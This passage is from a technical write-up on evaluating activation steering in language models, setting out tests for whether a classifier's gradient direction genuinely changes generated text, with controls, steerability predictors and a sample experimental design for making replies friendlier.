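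In a later, exploratory experiment, they replaced the whole activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position and 0.3% after a random change of the same size. This is unsurprising, because the activation just before a name has to contain what the later layers need to produce it, so the swap is a good positive control. If a swap at the same layer and tokens changes the output but the gradient step does not, the choice of layer and tokens does not explain the gradient step's failure.

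### Test 1: score the steered activation with other classifiers

To test a gradient direction, researchers can train several more classifiers for the same property, with different starting weights, designs and training texts. They then steer new activations with the original classifier's gradient and measure how much each new classifier's score changes. Bajwa and Poesio point out that thresholds aren't comparable across different kinds of probe, so each change should be expressed as a fraction of the gap between that classifier's average scores for the two classes.

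If only the original classifier's score rises, the direction exploits a quirk of that classifier. A rise in every classifier's score is still weak evidence that the direction is meaningful, because the classifiers share fragile features. Researchers have run this test on language models, and in K-Steering the second classifier's scores were far more favourable than those of the judge who read the text.

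All the classifiers may also have learned something other than the label. Han and colleagues studied moments when Qwen3.5-4B was about to name a wrong candidate before eventually answering correctly. Their probes identified the candidate it was about to name 96.6% of the time, but the final answer only 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). A probe that seems to detect a decision may therefore be detecting the next word. This depends on the setting, since a different kind of probe on Qwen3-8B identified the final answer better than the next option in exam questions. Adding a probe for the suspected rival property, such as customer service, would make the test more useful.

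### Test 2: judge the text

The most direct test is to generate replies to new prompts with and without the step, shuffle them, hide which is which, and have people or an independent language model rate the property, relevance and fluency separately. Steering researchers use this test widely. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) is a good example, with ten trained annotators rating shuffled, anonymous replies to 50 prompts.

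A pass shows that the text changed in the way the direction's label describes, provided that the raters can recognise the property. The test may fail because the push was too weak or too strong, so *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) sorts replies into under-steered, successfully steered and over-steered. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) labels corrupted text separately so that nonsense doesn't count as a normal reply.

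Most studies use a language model as the judge, and the evidence for these judges is mixed:

- **Ranking methods.** In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), 23 people rated 296 replies from four steering methods and an unsteered model. Their ratings put all five in the same order as the judge's. The absolute scores differed, because the judge was stricter about fluency.
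- **Rare outcomes.** In *Genesis Steering* (2026), a judge and a separate classifier agreed on 94.9% of 45,200 replies to harmful requests. But each found harmful compliance in only about a tenth of them, so random labels at the same rates would agree 81% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74.
- **Subtle styles.** In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), people agreed with only 55% of the judge's "informal" labels. The two annotators could see the judge's answer when they gave theirs, which may have inflated agreement, and they still disagreed with each other about some aspect of 47 of the 100 texts.
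- **Independence.** *MetaSteer* (2026) warns that steering studies often use one model both to generate outputs and to evaluate them. In its own check, on 50 outputs, the judge's agreement with a person was about 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but there was only one annotator.

A judge is therefore more reliable for comparing methods than for measuring how friendly a reply is. Anyone using a judge to rate tone should first compare its answers with those of several people who haven't seen the judge's.

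### Test 3: compare with a random direction and the mean difference

Researchers can compare the gradient's effect on the property with the effects of a random direction and the mean difference, applying each at a strength that causes the same side effect on neutral text. Sadeghi and Becker ran this test in their "I don't know" experiment. A random direction raised abstentions by 7, 9 and 1 percentage points in Llama, Qwen and Gemma, compared with 44, 30 and 18 for the mean difference.

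Comparison with a random direction also showed that steering can correct wrong answers without helping the models retrieve facts. For some questions, the first answer was wrong but at least one of five further samples was correct. Steering with the mean difference corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of these first answers, while steering with a random direction corrected 6%, 6% and 9%. Sadeghi and Becker conclude that these answers were nearly tied, so any small push could change them.

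A single random direction could be unusually strong or weak, so *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) draws a new one for each example. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), Yang, Jiang and colleagues instead shuffle the labels and then compute the mean difference as usual. The resulting direction comes from real activations, so activations on real text are more likely to vary along it than along a purely random direction.

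Pushes of the same nominal strength are not comparable. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that one coefficient can produce very different changes in different layers and models. It recommends reporting

$$\rho = \frac{\|h' - h\|}{\|h\|},$$

the length of the change as a fraction of the original activation h. This ratio describes the push, while the side effect describes what the push does to the model, so a study needs both.

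If the gradient steers the model better than a random direction does, this shows that it contains specific information. There is little reason to use a gradient that steers worse than the mean difference, though this result does not make the gradient an exploit.

For practical purposes, the comparison should also include a plain instruction such as "be friendly". Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including prompting and retraining, on two sizes of Gemma 2. No activation steering method produced a stronger expression of the target concept than prompting without causing more side effects. In the smaller model, a prompt raised the concept score by 0.96 out of 2 and lowered fluency by 0.01, while the mean difference raised it by 0.31 and lowered fluency by 0.26. In four other languages, the mean difference had the same effect on the concept but reduced fluency more than twice as much.

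### Test 4: compare the step that flips the classifier with the step that changes the text

You can test a gradient direction by gradually increasing the strength and recording two step sizes, the smallest that flips the classifier's verdict and the smallest that raises the blind rating by an amount chosen in advance. Then you divide the second by the first. A ratio near 1 suggests that the classifier and the later layers respond to the same change, while a very large ratio suggests an exploit.

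In the two-dimensional Gaussian example, suppose that the tone switches halfway between the two class means. A step along the classifier's gradient then has a ratio of 0.94 if the later layers use the second coordinate and 376 if they use the first. A step along the mean difference has a ratio of 1 in both cases, which makes that direction a natural reference.

The ratio is a proposal, but researchers have run parts of the test. Gao and colleagues' steps always brought the probe to its target probability, but the judged sentiment of the text rose only from 1.74 to 2.88 on a scale from 1 to 10. These scores come from the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced valid text. In another of their examples, steering toward hate speech produced the sentence "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

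A gradient direction may not change the text at any step size. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) steered along probe directions over a range of strengths, and in the cases without an effect, the response stayed flat across the whole range, which makes it less likely that the push was too small. The test can mislead if the text changes only because the activation has left the region that the model can process, so the rating must measure the named property and the text must still be coherent.

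### Test 5: feed the text back to the unsteered model

One test is to generate a reply with steering, then run the model on that reply without steering and apply the classifier to the new activations. Steering no longer changes the activations directly, so the score can rise only if the words have changed. The classifier also receives the kind of input it was trained on, activations that come from text alone. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost always produces activations that no prompt could produce.

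*Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) runs this test on language models with vectors for mathematical concepts. It measures how much the score changes, in standard deviations of the unsteered score, and counts a change below 0.1 as no effect. It also measures the steered text's loss under the unsteered model, and labels the text as degraded when that loss rises by 0.2 or more per token.

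On prompts that were not about concepts, steering moved the score in the intended direction for 48 of 53 concepts in a 32-billion-parameter model and for 36 in a 7-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the name of the steered concept appeared at most 0.01 times per 100 words, with or without steering. The text changed much less than the score, so a pass shows that steering had some effect on the wording, but a reader may not notice it.

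A step that only makes the reply sound like a help desk also passes this test if the probe has wrongly learned to associate that tone with the property it is meant to detect. Failure is more informative because it means that what the classifier detected in the steered activation did not appear in the text.

### Test 6: compare the gradients of retrained classifiers

Train the classifier several times on separate samples and compute each one's gradient at the same activations. Then take the cosine between every pair of gradients. If each gradient is a shared part of length s plus an independent random part of length n, the cosine between two of them is about

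$$c = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2}.$$

A cosine of 0.5 between two gradients means that half of each gradient's squared length is noise. Averaging five such gradients would raise the shared part to 83% of the squared length.

Gao and colleagues ran this test on linear probes and found a median cosine of 0.90, but any two of their retrained probes shared about 80% of their training examples. Probes trained on separate halves of the data would probably agree less. Agreement matters because the data often don't determine a single direction. In one of their models, a linear classifier could separate the training examples perfectly in 152 of 168 combinations of layer and dataset, and in such cases many different directions separate them equally well.

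Several directions may change the output, so low agreement doesn't prove that a direction is an exploit. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) computed steering vectors as mean differences from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in clearly different directions but steered about equally well.

### Test 7: relabel and retrain

This test would apply the main experiment of Ilyas and colleagues to activations, and remains a proposal for language models:

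1. Assign each natural activation a target label at random.
2. Steer it toward that label with the classifier's gradient, and replace its true label with the target.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the steered activations alone.
4. Test the new classifier on natural activations with their true labels.

For a linear classifier, the result is uninformative. Each activation moves by αw if its target is positive and by −αw if its target is negative, where w is the weight vector and α is the step size. Because the targets are random, the averages of the two groups after the move differ by 2αw, apart from chance differences. A new classifier that uses this difference as its weights therefore recovers the old weights, up to scale. In the two-dimensional example, it scores 98% on natural activations, the same as the old classifier, so the test only measures the old classifier's accuracy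 again.

Sending every activation to the opposite label, as in the fixed-target version for images, does not solve this. For two Gaussian classes with covariance Σ and mean difference Δμ, the relabelled groups have a mean difference of 2αw − Δμ. The best new classifier has weights

$$u = \Sigma^{-1}(2\alpha w - \Delta\mu) = 2\alpha\Sigma^{-1}w - w,$$

and it beats chance on natural activations when uᵀΔμ is positive, which requires

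$$\alpha\|w\| > \frac{w^\top\Delta\mu}{2\|w\|}.$$

The right-hand side is the distance from a class mean to the old decision boundary. The test therefore passes whenever the step is long enough to change the old classifier's prediction on an average example, regardless of how the later layers process the direction.

A nonlinear classifier takes a different step at each activation, so the new classifier can't just copy one vector, but part of the step may still be nearly constant. One control is to replace every step toward a label with the average step toward that label, then retrain the new classifier. Only the accuracy above this control comes from the gradient adapting to each activation.

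A result better than the control's shows that the steps contain a real regularity of the data, because the new classifier never saw a correctly labelled natural activation. It does not show that the steps control the output, since the test does not involve the later layers. For example, a probe that used only the unread directions in GPT-2 Small's MLP might pass perfectly without changing any words in the output.

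A failure needs its own check, because the new classifier may not have learned. In one part of their study, Han and colleagues found that training loss fell for only 2 of 12 probes. They reported no result from these probes and warned that a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is absent.

### Predicting where steering will succeed

Some researchers try to predict, before steering, which properties a vector can control. Bhattarai and Alhanai compare the distance between the class averages with the spread of each class:

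$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\Delta\mu\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^+) + \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^-)},$$

where Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ are the covariances of the two classes and tr adds up the variances of all coordinates. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, this signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with steerability. The correlation stayed at 0.74 after they controlled for either the dataset or the layer.

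This ratio is very different from a probe's accuracy. In the two-dimensional example, removing the class difference in the second coordinate lowers the ratio only from 0.52 to 0.50, although the best classifier's accuracy falls from 98% to 69%. Small differences in coordinates that vary little have little effect on the ratio, but they are what make a classifier both accurate and fragile.

Braun reached a similar result on 36 behaviours in Llama 2. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired examples pointed in similar directions and when the two classes were well separated along the mean difference.

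*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an earlier layer. For 24 pairs of possible answers in five models, the lens's best accuracy at any layer correlated strongly with the steering effect (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91). Across tasks with different formats, however, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant.

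Billa's results also show why a readable property may not be steerable. At a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small network could recover the correct answer more than 70% of the time in all five groups of tasks, but the logit lens recovered none of the answers and steering with the mean difference had no effect. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds a similar mismatch in multimodal models, where steering usually works best at an earlier layer than probing. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) lists further examples, including agents that fail to use a tool even though a probe detects the need for it almost perfectly.

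These predictors can prevent wasted experiments but can't replace testing. They concern the mean difference, not a nonlinear classifier's gradient. Their evidence comes from multiple-choice questions or single-word answers, while tone develops over a whole reply. The results are also only correlations, as Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge.

### A complete design for friendliness

The following design asks whether a classifier's gradient makes a model's replies friendlier, and whether robust training improves it. All the numbers are illustrative.

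The test uses 4,000 texts, 1,000 in each of four groups: friendly customer service replies, curt customer service replies, friendly private letters and curt private letters. Because the groups are equal in size, friendliness is not correlated with customer service. Of these texts, 1,600 are for training the guiding probes and computing the mean difference, 1,200 for training independent probes, 400 for choosing settings and 800 for the final classifier tests. All texts by one author or company should stay in the same part, because overlap between parts can affect the results. When Gao and colleagues tested their probe on a set of factual statements, its lead over a rival method fell from 1.94 percentage points to 0.01 once no subject appeared in more than one part.

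The test should use 100 prompts to choose the layer and the strengths, and another 200 for the final comparison. The layer should be the one where the mean difference steers best, since the best layer for probing may be a poor one for steering.

The test uses an ordinary probe with two hidden layers of 256 units and a robust probe of the same design. The robust probe is trained against attacks of 2%, 5% or 10% of the average activation length, measured in the original units. The 
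right size is the largest of these that lowers accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Both probes should steer with the gradient of the log-probability. A third probe is trained only on friendly customer-service replies and curt private letters, so that it learns a false association between friendliness and customer service.

Rescale every gradient to the same length before choosing a strength. Then adjust each direction's strength until its side effect is within 5% of the side effect that the mean difference produces at ρ = 0.1. Repeat the test with a quarter of that target and with four times that target, but base the main conclusion on the original target.

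The controls should include the mean difference, unsteered replies, a new random direction for each prompt, a mean difference from shuffled labels, and a plain instruction to be friendly. The positive control is to run the model with and without that instruction, giving both runs the same text at every token, and to copy the activation at the chosen layer from the instructed run into the other one.

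A judge model from a different model family rates each reply from 0 to 10 on friendliness, resemblance to customer service, relevance and fluency. The judge is not told which method produced each reply. Three people rate the replies to 50 of the prompts without seeing the judge's scores.

**Sample size.** Every method answers the same prompts, so the comparison uses the difference between two replies to one prompt. If these differences have a standard deviation s, and d is the smallest average difference worth detecting, the number of prompts needed is

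$$n = \left(\frac{(z_{\text{error}} + z_{\text{power}})\,s}{d}\right)^2.$$

With s = 2 and d = 0.5, a test with a 5% chance of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference needs 126 prompts (the z values are 1.96 and 0.84). The four main comparisons are between each of the two gradients and both the random direction and the mean difference. Dividing the 5% among them raises 1.96 to 2.50 and the requirement to 179 prompts, so 200 are enough. The 50 prompts that people rate are enough to reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 points or more, so those ratings serve to check the judge and can't settle a close comparison.

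A difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two methods are equal, so "no friendlier" and "matches" in the table mean that the whole 95% interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With 200 prompts, the interval extends about 0.28 points on either side of the estimate.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The positive control does not make replies friendlier | No conclusion; change the layer or the tokens |
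| Only the guiding probe's score rises, and replies are no friendlier than unsteered ones | The gradient exploits a quirk of that probe |
| The independent probes' scores rise too, but replies are no friendlier at any budget | The gradient follows a real pattern that does not control tone at this layer |
| Replies become friendlier, but a random direction does as much | The change is a general effect of disturbing the model |
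| Replies sound more like customer service but no friendlier | The probe has learned a false association |
| Friendliness rises only when relevance or fluency falls sharply | The direction is too damaging to use |
| The ordinary gradient matches the random direction, and the robust one beats it and matches the mean difference | Robust training helps, but the mean difference works as well for less computation |
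| Both gradients beat the random direction and match each other | The ordinary gradient is already meaningful |
| A gradient beats the random direction and the mean difference | Adapting the step to each activation helps; repeat with new prompts and another model |

The deliberately confounded probe checks the experiment's design. Its gradient should make replies sound more like customer service than the other gradients do. If the judge rates those replies as friendlier but people do not, the judge shares the probe's false association between customer-service language and friendliness, so its ratings can't show whether a gradient makes replies friendlier.
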